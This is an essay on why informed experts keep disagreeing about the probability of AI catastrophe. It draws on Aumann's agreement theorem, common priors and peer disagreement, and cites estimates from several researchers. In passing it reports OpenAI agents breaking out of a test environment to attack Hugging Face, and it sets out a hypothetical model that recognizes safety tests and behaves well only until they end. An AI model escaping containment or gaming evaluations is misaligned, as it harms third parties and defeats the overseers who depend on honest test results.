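# Why informed experts keep differing about AI risk after they have shared their estimates

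## The spread of expert estimates and why it is puzzling

Researchers who work on advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Many of them state their view as a percentage, informally called P(doom), which is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Risk researchers use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. People who give a P(doom) do not always mean this, so readers need to know what event each estimate covers, and by what date, before comparing them.

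Many of the people who give these estimates have known one another's views for years. They read each other's work, argue in public and in some cases have shared employers or prizes. Yet in late 2026 their estimates still ranged from roughly zero to 99.99%.

### The estimates in late 2026

A burst of statements from inside the AI companies followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that this was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Three weeks later Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google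 DeepMind, said he saw at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story gives no period for his figure. Both figures are minimums, and neither man ruled out a much higher chance.

Geoffrey Irving gave a higher estimate. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before serving as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He set no deadline for the deaths, but he expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He said the figure was not precise and that he meant it to convey that several basic debates about AI remain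 open.

Other well-known people have given estimates above and below these. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said 10% to 20% in August, that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

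Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is at the low end. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him for Fortune and found him not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, although the "zero concerns" in the headline refers to recent incidents of AI agents acting out of bounds. LeCun gave no percentage or time frame, but Scribner quotes him as calling doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, made a narrower claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but granted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will presumably arrive eventually.

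Paul Christiano is the hardest to place on a single scale, because he has answered several different questions. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own are in control on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as one individual facing the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would still call it a takeover if nobody did.

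He gave further figures in the same lectures and in an interview days later. The accounts are *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), and the interviewer's summary, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Event | Period and condition | Christiano's estimate | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
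| AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | Field |
| AI takeover | Three years, if development goes as fast as possible | Something like a coin flip | Wells |
| AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Constantin |
| AI takeover | One year, if developers race without precautions | Significantly more than 10% | Constantin |
| Death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | One year | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
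| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 | Patel |

These estimates are more consistent than they first appear. The 20% covers collateral damage, which the 10% for takeover leaves out. A steady 10% a year would compound to about 27% over three years, and Christiano said much of the risk lies beyond the coming year. But a headline writer could accurately give his estimate as 10%, 20%, 33% or 50%.

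### Credences and how evidence changes them

Each of these numbers is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim as a measure of how strongly they believe it. There have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. The usual test of a credence is whether it responds to evidence in the right way.

A person's prior is their credence before taking in a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their credence afterward. The posterior is easiest to calculate using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a car's gearbox is failing, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a warning light comes on. The light comes on in 75% of cars with a failing gearbox and 25% of cars with a sound one, so it is three times as likely if the gearbox is failing. The mechanic multiplies the odds by three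 and gets 3 to 4, a posterior of about 43%.

A colleague then inspects the car and says the gearbox is failing. If she says this three times as often about failing gearboxes as about sound ones, and she reached her verdict independently of the light, her verdict triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If she only repeated what the light showed, her verdict adds nothing. How much another person's opinion should count therefore depends on what she knows that the listener does not, and on how well she judges it.

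An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and reliable on a question as oneself. Studies of AI risk usually recruit two groups of possible peers. Domain experts are chosen by the organizers for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or AI risk. Superforecasters are generalists who made highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about world events a few months or years away. It is far from obvious that either group should regard the other as peers on a question about the end of humanity.

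### The puzzle

If an informed person's estimate is evidence, then someone who learns it should adjust their own. That new estimate is also evidence, so the first person should adjust in turn. If they repeat this exchange often enough, their estimates should converge, whoever is right, as long as each sees the other as a source of information. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strong form of this result in 1976, under strict assumptions.

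Experts can keep differing after they learn each other's views. Marcus reprinted Hubinger's post in full and accepted it as good evidence of what people at the AI companies really believe, but still rejected the forecast. Disagreement also persists without hostility or contempt. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, puts the probability of doom at only a few percent. It reports that David Manley, whom the writer counts among the most philosophically competent people he has met, once told him about 30%. The post says this doesn't sound crazy, but stays at a few percent. If "a few percent" means 3%, the two men's odds differ by a factor of about 14.

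If experts' estimates are not evidence of anything, nobody has a reason to change their mind on hearing someone else's P(doom), and the puzzle mostly goes away. Shendruk (2026) argues this in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoting the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. But this objection applies equally to a confident near-zero estimate and to one of 50%. A guess by someone who has spent a decade on a problem can also be worth something even when nobody can write down the model behind it, and a listener who gives it any value should adjust their own estimate at least a little.

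### What private information can explain

One possible explanation is that the experts have seen different evidence. Private information, which one party has and the other lacks, explains many ordinary disagreements, and some certainly exists here. OpenAI said in late September that it had held back a model more powerful than those it released, so its staff know things about that model that outsiders do not. The leading companies also keep their training methods secret. Researchers who work with a system for months develop a feel for how it behaves that is hard to convey in a paper. Christiano seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that the last three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people who track the field closely. Even the estimates may be partly private. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the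 press and express more fear among colleagues.

Still, private information can't explain much of the disagreement, because most of the material in dispute is public. The arguments are in books, papers and blog posts, and newspapers have covered the most discussed incidents. When Christiano explained what had changed his mind, he cited, among other things, the publicly known fact that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

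The estimates also do not track access to large AI laboratories. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, so his lack of worry does not come from a lack of inside experience. Hinton, at the University of Toronto, gives a range that overlaps with those of people inside the companies.

People at the same company also differ, even though they share much of the same confidential evidence. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported a remark by the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That implies a real spread within one company, although Marks gave no figures. His remark could also support the private-information account, since senior staff may see more. But it would fit equally well if worried people stay longer and get promoted, or if years of thinking about the subject make people worry. Jason Wolfe,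 a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the current pace of progress frightening.

Even in principle, private information explains only why two people differ before they compare estimates, so a gap that persists after years of comparison needs another explanation. An outsider can learn from an unreleased model without seeing it, by knowing that Hubinger may have seen such systems and that his estimate is more than 10%. If the outsider trusts Hubinger's judgment, that estimate already reflects much of what Hubinger knows.

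### Other explanations

Six possible explanations remain. People may start from different priors. They may read the same evidence differently. They may be answering different questions, since small changes in wording can change the event they have in mind. Some may know the arguments better than others. Each side may distrust the other's judgment and so give the other's estimates little weight. Social pressures or personal motives may keep people from changing their estimates.

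The statements of late 2026, and a few older ones, include at least one plausible example of each. For priors, a commenter on *ai might kill everyone* put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in 10 million. The commenter started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, around a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade before any adjustment. Moving from the commenter's figure to Hubinger's 10% would take evidence about a million times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not. Two people who agree about every recent development in AI can therefore still give very different estimates if one of them starts from a prior that low.

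Experts' different readings of shared evidence show most plainly in their reactions to a hack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed containment, said the agents had done what people asked of them, and called such incidents entirely preventable. Christiano discussed the same hack in his opening lecture and said the field had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

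The question an estimate answers can also change when someone reports the estimate. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly, including the phrase "within the next decade", but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. That cuts his ten years to about four, and a reader who thinks 10% is absurd for the shorter period may accept it for the longer one.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as layers: the objections that come to mind at once, the standard answers, the replies to those answers, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections belonged to the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. It was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he had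 said little that was new to Yudkowsky. Unequal knowledge of the arguments explains that conversation well, but it is a poor explanation of LeCun's views, since he has been arguing about the subject in public for years.

LeCun's case looks more like distrust. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, meaning effective altruism, the movement behind the forum mentioned above. He also called Amodei "deluded". Marcus doubts competence instead, and sees little reason to think staff at AI companies have broad expertise beyond their technical field. Someone who sincerely holds either view can reasonably hear a colleague's estimate of 10% and keep their own.

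Motives can also affect the person listening. Gowers admits that he resisted thinking about extinction from AI partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), a researcher describes at first assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying, which is the kind of deference we would expect to be more common. After ten years in the field, the researcher had decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical, and traced them to earlier cycles of hype about AI. Someone who explains colleagues' opinions this way no longer counts those opinions as evidence about AI.

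## What theory says about people who know each other's estimates

AI experts' continued disagreement is puzzling only if there is good reason to expect them to agree. The best reason is a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in four pages in *Agreeing to Disagree*. He published it "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are right. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recalled that they couldn't believe the result when they came across it as students in 1977, and neither could their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow.

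### Aumann's theorem

Aumann imagined two people who do not know which of several possible states of the world is the real one. Each state settles everything they might want to know, including whether a certain event happens. He assumed that they have a common prior, meaning that they agreed on the probability of each state before either learned anything. Each then gets some private information and updates on it correctly by multiplying odds, as the mechanic did in the earlier example, which is called Bayesian updating. Their posteriors are the probabilities they give the event after updating. Aumann assumed that these are common knowledge, meaning that both people know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

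If all this holds, the two posteriors are equal, and the two people, in Aumann's phrase, "cannot agree to disagree". This is true even if they have quite different evidence and neither knows the other's.

To see why, suppose every pupil in a school belongs to exactly one class and one sports team. If 30% of the pupils in every class are left-handed, then 30% of the whole school is left-handed. It can't also be true that 40% of the pupils in every team are left-handed, because then 40% of the school would be.

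The pupils now represent possible states of the world, and the left-handed ones are the states in which the event happens. Ana knows which class the true state is in, and Ben knows which team. The school is the set of states that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge between them. If it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is q1, it must be q1 for every class in the school. With p for the prior, this means that p(event and class) = q1 × p(class) for every class. Adding up the classes gives p(event and school) = q1 × p(school), so the event has probability q1 in the school as a whole. If Ben's posterior, q2, is also common knowledge, adding up his teams gives p(event and school) = q2 × p(school), so q1 = q2. This last step requires a common prior because Ana and Ben must use the same p to measure the school.

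Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's figure. In Aumann's own example there are four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Ana knows only that it is 1 or 2, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Ben knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, yet the figures differ. They aren't common knowledge, because Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his. He thinks the state could be 3, in which case Ana would know only that it was 3 or 4 and couldn't tell whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

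Ana and Ben can resolve this by telling each other their estimates. Once Ben says 1/3, both know that the state is not 4. If Ana still says 1/2, Ben can rule out state 3, because in that state she would now say 0. He then changes his estimate to 1/2, and they agree.

### How an exchange of estimates reaches agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people will eventually agree if they keep announcing their current posteriors and updating on what they hear. The proof assumes that they have a common prior and that there are finitely many things they might have learned.

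The steps can look strange from outside. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with nine equally likely states and an event that happens in states 3 and 4. Ana learns which of three groups contains the true state: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Ben learns the same about three different groups: {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each knows the other's three possible groups, but not which one the other has seen. The true state is 1, so Ana sees {1,2,3} and Ben sees {1,2,3,4}. If they take turns stating their estimates, the exchange goes as follows.

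| Announcement | What the listener can work out |
|---|---|
| Ana says 1/3 | Ana has {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. Ben knew that already. |
| Ben says 1/2 | Ben has {1,2,3,4}. Ana knew that already. |
| Ana says 1/3 again | Ana does not have {4,5,6}. If she did, she would now know that the state was 4 and would have said 1. |
| Ben says 1/3 | They agree. |

Ben changes his mind after Ana repeats her first announcement. The repetition gives him new information because it shows that hearing his announcement didn't change her mind.

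This example ends quickly, but others can take much longer. According to Liang, the number of steps is always less than the number of groups Ana might have seen plus the number Ben might have seen. That limit can be large, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of rounds there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step and only then agree.

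People who share only their estimates do not always reach the same conclusion they would have reached by sharing their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret and estimate the probability that the two numbers match. Both say 1/6 whatever they roll, so they learn nothing about each other's roll however often they repeat their estimates. If Alice told Bob that she rolled a 6, he would know whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different estimate, so Bob can work out Alice's roll from her estimate. This requires people to state exact figures, because many different bodies of evidence could lead an expert to say "about 10%".

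The review also explains that people who exchange estimates should not always end up somewhere between them. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased toward heads, landing heads 90% of the time, or toward tails, landing tails 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so both give a 90% probability that the coin favors heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin should raise his estimate to about 94%. There is an even chance that she saw a different flip, so her report is further evidence, though weaker than a second flip would be. Two researchers who both say 10% might likewise both have reason to change their estimates, in a direction that depends on where they started and how much of their evidence they share.

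### What a long disagreement shows

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that a transcript of people's estimates can't show that they broke one of the rules, even if they argued for years without moving. For any finite list of alternating estimates, however erratic, in which nobody claims complete certainty, there is some common prior and some pattern of private information under which two perfectly rational people would have said exactly those things. They construct a case in which both speakers say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4.

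*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) describes a weaker but more useful test. If two people have a common prior, neither should be able to predict publicly which way the other will differ from them next. In the nine-state example, after Ana first says 1/3, an onlooker knows that the state is one of 1 to 6. Ben will say 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, which averages to Ana's 1/3. Ben may well disagree with her, but the onlooker can't tell in advance whether his estimate will be higher or lower.

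*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives an example. Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice hears this and says 90%. If they were ideal reasoners with a common prior, the best forecast of Bob's next estimate, based only on what the two have said, would be 90%. In practice, we might expect Bob to go up only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

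The debate about AI is very different. Anyone who had heard Hinton give a range of 10% to 20% could safely have predicted that LeCun's next statement would be far lower. A single long disagreement between ideal reasoners might be due to chance, but when onlookers can predict the direction of disagreement between dozens of people, year after year, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

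### Whether agreement would take too long

Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can reach approximate agreement without a very long conversation, though he had suspected otherwise when he began working on the question. To end up within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, each of which can be as short as two bits. For a 90% chance of ending up within 10 percentage points, that is on the order of 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much they know, so two researchers with a common prior who have each read thousands of pages can't excuse their disagreement by saying they would have to go through all of them.

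The difficulty of the calculations is a better explanation for why people keep disagreeing. Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power could imitate the process, but the time his method takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. The LessWrong review makes the same point about ordinary people, who often can't tell what a colleague's new estimate implies about her evidence. They would do better to share their evidence directly. AI researchers mostly do that already, in papers and public arguments, so it is hard to attribute all of their disagreement to the difficulty of interpreting each other's percentages.

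People can also agree without being accurate, as two people would if they both ignored their evidence and said 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which an exchange that aims only at agreement also makes both people accurate. Roughly, one person's information must become less valuable the more the other already knows. When two pieces of evidence mean little separately but a lot together, as with the dice, people can agree while both are far from the estimate their combined evidence supports.

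### Relaxing common knowledge and perfect reasoning

No two people have strict common knowledge of anything as intricate as each other's views on AI, but the theorem also holds under considerably weaker conditions. For example, messages take time to arrive, and if the delay is uncertain, people never reach strict common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) still recovers the 1982 result by comparing what one person believed when sending a message with what the other believed when receiving it, rather than what both believed at the same instant.

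People may also mishear each other or doubt each other's sincerity. Cowen and Hanson explain why a small doubt can justify only a small disagreement. Suppose Mary thinks there is a 5% chance that John is joking. Her estimate is a weighted average of what she would believe if he were serious (95%) and what she would believe if he were joking (5%), so the doubt can shift it by at most five percentage points.

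Five percentage points is sometimes a lot for AI risk. It would cover the whole gap between estimates of 0.1% and 5%, but little of the gap between LeCun's estimate and Irving's 50%. Uncertainty about what a figure means is also larger than 5% in this field, as Christiano's various estimates show. This uncertainty can produce large gaps between two people's estimates, but those gaps should close once they agree on a definition.

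Real people don't meet the assumption of perfect reasoning either. Cowen and Hanson argue that a "rational core" is enough. They compare a person to a company whose employees are biased but whose chief executive knows this and corrects for it. The company's official statements could still be rational. The corrections would often be wrong, but a chief executive who understood that would take other companies' statements seriously.

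Distrust is harder to rule out as a cause of lasting disagreement. Aumann noted that people who respect one another may still suspect each other of systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. If Ben thinks Ana does this, he will learn less from her estimate. Cowen and Hanson answer that her reliability is also a question of fact. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give more weight to what Mary saw. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they can exchange estimates about that too. Two people with a common prior would end up agreeing about who is more biased, and then about the original question. People who reason correctly can keep distrusting each other indefinitely only if their priors differ. It is then much harder to decide how much weight to give a peer who disagrees.

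### Different priors

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and Sam thinks there is a 0.1% chance. They both see some new evidence, and agree that it is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ruth's odds go from 1:3 to 5:3, which is a probability of 62.5%. Sam's go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62.

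If more evidence of the same strength comes in, and each piece is independent of the rest, their credences change as follows.

| Pieces of evidence | Ruth | Sam | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.5% | 62.0 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 2.4% | 86.8 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 11.1% | 86.5 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 61.0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75.8% | 24.1 |
| 6 | 99.98% | 94.0% | 6.0 |

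Ruth's odds are 333 times Sam's in every row. After two or three pieces of evidence, she is almost certain while he still thinks she is probably wrong, and an onlooker might easily conclude that one of them is refusing to face the facts. The gap between their probabilities returns to its original size after five pieces.

Telling each other their estimates does not help. When Ruth says 62.5%, Sam, who knows that she started at 25%, can work out that she has seen evidence worth a factor of five. He has seen the same evidence, so he learns nothing. If she had also seen something confidential that doubled her odds, she would have said 77%, and Sam should have doubled his own odds in response. He would then have absorbed everything Ruth knows, but his estimate would only have risen from 0.5% to 1%.

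*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) states that people with different priors who exchange announcements as in the 1982 model may disagree forever. But dropping the common prior does not make every combination of beliefs possible, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* looks for results that still hold without it. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example in which two people start with opposed views and must still come to agree. One is sure that the true state is a or b, and the other is sure that it is c or d. Both would consider a and b equally likely if they learned that the true state was one of them. Once each is certain that it is a or b, and certain that the other is too, both give a probability of 1/2 to a. A common prior is enough for agreement, but people can also reach it if they agree about what would follow from the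 evidence they come to share.

### Different readings of the same evidence

The table offers some hope, because Ruth and Sam's estimates eventually converge. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth at least some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. So two people who see the same long run of evidence should agree, whatever their priors. But this assumes that they know how the evidence relates to the truth, which in Ruth and Sam's case meant agreeing on the factor of five.

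*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when people are slightly unsure how often signals match the true state. Its model has two possible states, A and B, and an endless public series of signals, each "a" or "b". If everyone knows that the signal matches the state 70% of the time, the long-run share of "a" signals will be 70% in state A and 30% in state B, so everyone will learn which state is real.

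Now suppose Ruth begins with a credence of 2/3 in A and Sam with 1/3. Ruth is almost sure that the signals match the state about 70% of the time, while Sam is almost sure that they match it about 75% of the time. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are meaningless, in which case any share of "a" signals is possible. If the share settles at 70%, Ruth sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain of A. Sam expected 75% or 25%, and after enough signals he can't explain 70% as chance, so he concludes that the signals are meaningless and goes back to 1/3. If the share had settled at 75%, Sam would have become nearly certain of A and Ruth would have gone back to 2/3. With these priors, they end up at least a third apart wherever the share settles.

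Oddly, the doubt can be as small as you like. Before the signals arrive, Ruth is almost certain that she will learn the truth and Sam will not, and Sam is almost certain of the reverse. Their views may also come very close for a long time, then separate again once the record is long enough to distinguish 70% from 75%. Acemoglu and colleagues found that disagreement lasts when the probability people give to surprising frequencies shrinks slowly as the surprise grows, but not when it shrinks as fast as it does under the normal, bell-shaped distribution.

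More of the same evidence can stop supporting a conclusion when it makes people doubt the source, and when this happens depends on how much they trusted the source at first. For example, a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work would think well of a professor up for promotion with three papers there, and better of one with five. But if a candidate had 2,000, the president would question the journal's standards.

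AI safety tests can have this problem from the first result. Suppose Ruth and Sam both think there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend. The model then passes a safety test that 95% of well-aligned models would pass. Sam thinks a misaligned model would have only a 10% chance of passing, so his credence in misalignment falls to 2.6%. Ruth thinks a misaligned model would recognize the test and behave well until it was over, so she gives it a 95% chance of passing too. She stays at 20% because she considers the result equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned.

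If the model passes two more tests like this, and Sam treats them as independent, his estimate will fall to about 0.03%. Ruth's will still be 20%, or might rise slightly if she thinks an honest model makes occasional slips and one that is gaming the test does not. They started with the same credences about the model, saw the same results and made no mistakes in arithmetic. More tests of the same kind will not make their estimates converge. They need evidence that they would interpret in the same way, such as a test that Ruth agrees the model could not have recognized.

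A disagreement about what evidence means is formally also a difference in priors. As Aaronson observes, people with a true common prior would agree in advance on how to weigh any possible evidence. In practice, evidence eventually reduces a difference in starting credences, while it can leave a disagreement about what evidence means unchanged or make it worse.

### Whether reasonable people can have different priors

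The theorem would be of little practical interest if people could choose any prior they liked, but the economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his result might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because they may suspect each other of bias.

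Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists insist on common priors. Economists accept that people can have different tastes without being irrational. Savage's standard theory of decisions treats probabilities as personal in the same way, but in practice economists were unwilling to use them like that. Morris also argued from the theorem that if a common prior makes public disagreement impossible, models with a common prior will fail to explain something important about the world, because public disagreement is widespread. *Rationality of Belief* traces the permissive view, that a belief is rational as long as it is consistent with the person's other beliefs, back to the 1930s and describes it as the usual view in economics.

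This goes too far if it puts priors beyond criticism. Cowen and Hanson note that evidence rarely settles a disputed question completely, so someone who accepts every prior must accept nearly every belief. That person could not object to either Yampolskiy's 99.99% or the forum commenter's one in 10 million. The comparison with tastes is also weak, because probabilities, unlike tastes, can be checked against outcomes, as weather forecasts are, although nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true.

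Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to show that different priors are unreasonable without assuming that everyone must start with the same one. A person's prior came from somewhere, such as genes, upbringing or early teachers. Hanson asks each person to imagine not yet knowing which prior they would get, and to form beliefs about how people get their priors. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, requires a person's prior to match what their pre-prior would become if they learned who got which prior.

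Suppose I have prior P and you have prior P′. The condition requires my pre-prior to give an event probability P(event) if we got these priors, and P′(event) if we had got each other's. If I think that swapping our priors would not have affected whether the event happens, those two probabilities must be equal, so P and P′ agree about the event.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be pre-rational, each must think that their own prior would have favored a smaller universe only if the universe were more likely to be small, and that the other's prior doesn't depend on the truth in this way. Ordinary accounts of where beliefs come from don't support such a difference between the two priors. If a woman inherited her mother's optimism and her brother inherited their father's pessimism, she has no reason to think she inherited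 optimism because it was correct.

Critics have questioned whether the condition is reasonable. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that a person would have had far worse beliefs if born in the Dark Ages, and that the sensible view is that this other self would have been mistaken. Someone who takes that view fails Hanson's test but does not seem irrational. Hanson accepted that such a person is not pre-rational. He said he was interested in people who all believe that none of them is crazy, and wanted to rule out the reply that they could still have different priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* says that the argument is not clearly right, but that it is a strong reason for common priors if it is. Even then, it would show Ruth and Sam only that they can't both keep their priors while regarding the difference as an accident,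 not which number to adopt.

Even after these objections, I think anyone who relies on an unusual prior should still be able to give a reason why their way of arriving at it was better than other people's.

People in the AI debate offer explanations of where their opponents' views came from, as LeCun did with effective altruism. Hanson's condition also requires them to explain why their own views had a better origin.

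Cowen and Hanson ask whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others, a question that does not depend on which priors are rational. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Human DNA could well encode a general tendency to believe that one reasons better than other people, though it can't encode a separate opinion on every disputed topic. Combined with chance differences in how people first came across a subject, that tendency could produce an endless supply of disagreements.

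Yet people readily criticize this tendency in others, such as a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest. By this they mean that people break rules they would hold others to, usually without noticing, and not that people lie about their views. The argument is plausible for everyday quarrels but weaker for AI risk, because surveys of professional vanity don't show how much of any particular expert's estimate comes from overconfidence. Cowen and Hanson also remark that people who have learned the theory still disagree frequently, and Hanson himself has had a long public disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI.

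### The assumption that fails most plainly for AI risk

AI researchers violate every assumption of the theorem to some degree, most clearly the assumption of a common prior. Vague definitions and doubts about sincerity make common knowledge harder to reach, but people can reduce both by talking. Distrust is harder to reduce, but between people who reason well it lasts only if their priors differ. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also singles out identical priors as the problematic assumption in applying the theorem to real decisions, and notes that people often fail to agree even after thorough briefing and joint discussion.

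The clearest sign that experts lack a common prior is how differently LeCun and Christiano interpreted the Hugging Face hack, although they knew the same public facts about it. People with a common prior would already have agreed on how likely such a hack was if AI is hard to control, and on how likely it was if AI is not hard to control.

Differences in starting credences, or priors, are harder to establish because nobody can observe them directly. What people call their prior usually comes from years of reading. The forum commenter started from evidence about how long mammal species last, but the choice to treat a species that is building advanced AI as a typical mammal did not come from that evidence.

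People's responses to a public event should show whether they differ in their starting credences or in how they interpret evidence. If they differ only in their starting credences, the event should multiply everyone's odds by about the same factor. If they interpret the event differently, the factors will differ, and some people's estimates may move in opposite directions. These factors are hard to see in percentages. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.5% has responded to the evidence as strongly as someone who goes from 25% to 62.5%, because both have multiplied their odds by about five.

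## Whether an expert should move toward a disagreeing peer

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to two people with different priors, but each still has to decide how to respond to the other's estimate. Philosophers have argued about a simple version of this problem since the early 2000s. Two people who regard each other as epistemic peers have the same evidence and have discussed it fully, but their credences still differ. Philosophers who hold a conciliatory view think both should move a long way toward each other, while those who hold a steadfast view think a person can reasonably stay at or near their original credence.

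### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends at dinner agree to leave a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

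Christensen argues the same about two weather forecasters who have the same data, training and record. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Before looking at the data, each would have said that if they disagreed, both were equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knew that they would find their own reasoning convincing if that happened. Finding it convincing therefore gives neither forecaster a reason to think the other is more likely to be wrong.

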